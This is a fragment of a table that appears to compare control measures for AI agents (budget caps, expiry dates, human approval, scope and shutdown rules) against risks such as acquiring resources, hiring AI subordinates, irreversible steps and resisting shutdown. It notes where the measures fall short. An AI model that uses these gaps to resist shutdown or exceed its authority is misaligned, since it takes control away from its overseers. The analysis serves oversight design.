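| Budget cap | Limited by what the money can buy | Limited by what the money can buy | Strongly limited if the cap includes income | Limited if subordinates share the cap | Little effect on cheap methods |
| Expiry date | Limited by time | Limited by time | Limited by time | Limited if subordinates' authority also expires | Remains possible before expiry |
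| Human approval | Depends on the reviewers | Depends on the reviewers | Strong for large purchases | Strong if hiring needs approval | Strong for steps that nobody can undo |
| Rules on scope and shutdown | Unclear for "at least" targets | Unclear for "at least" targets | Limited to what operators allow | AI subordinates must also stop | Ends resistance to shutdown, but not lasting laws or funds |
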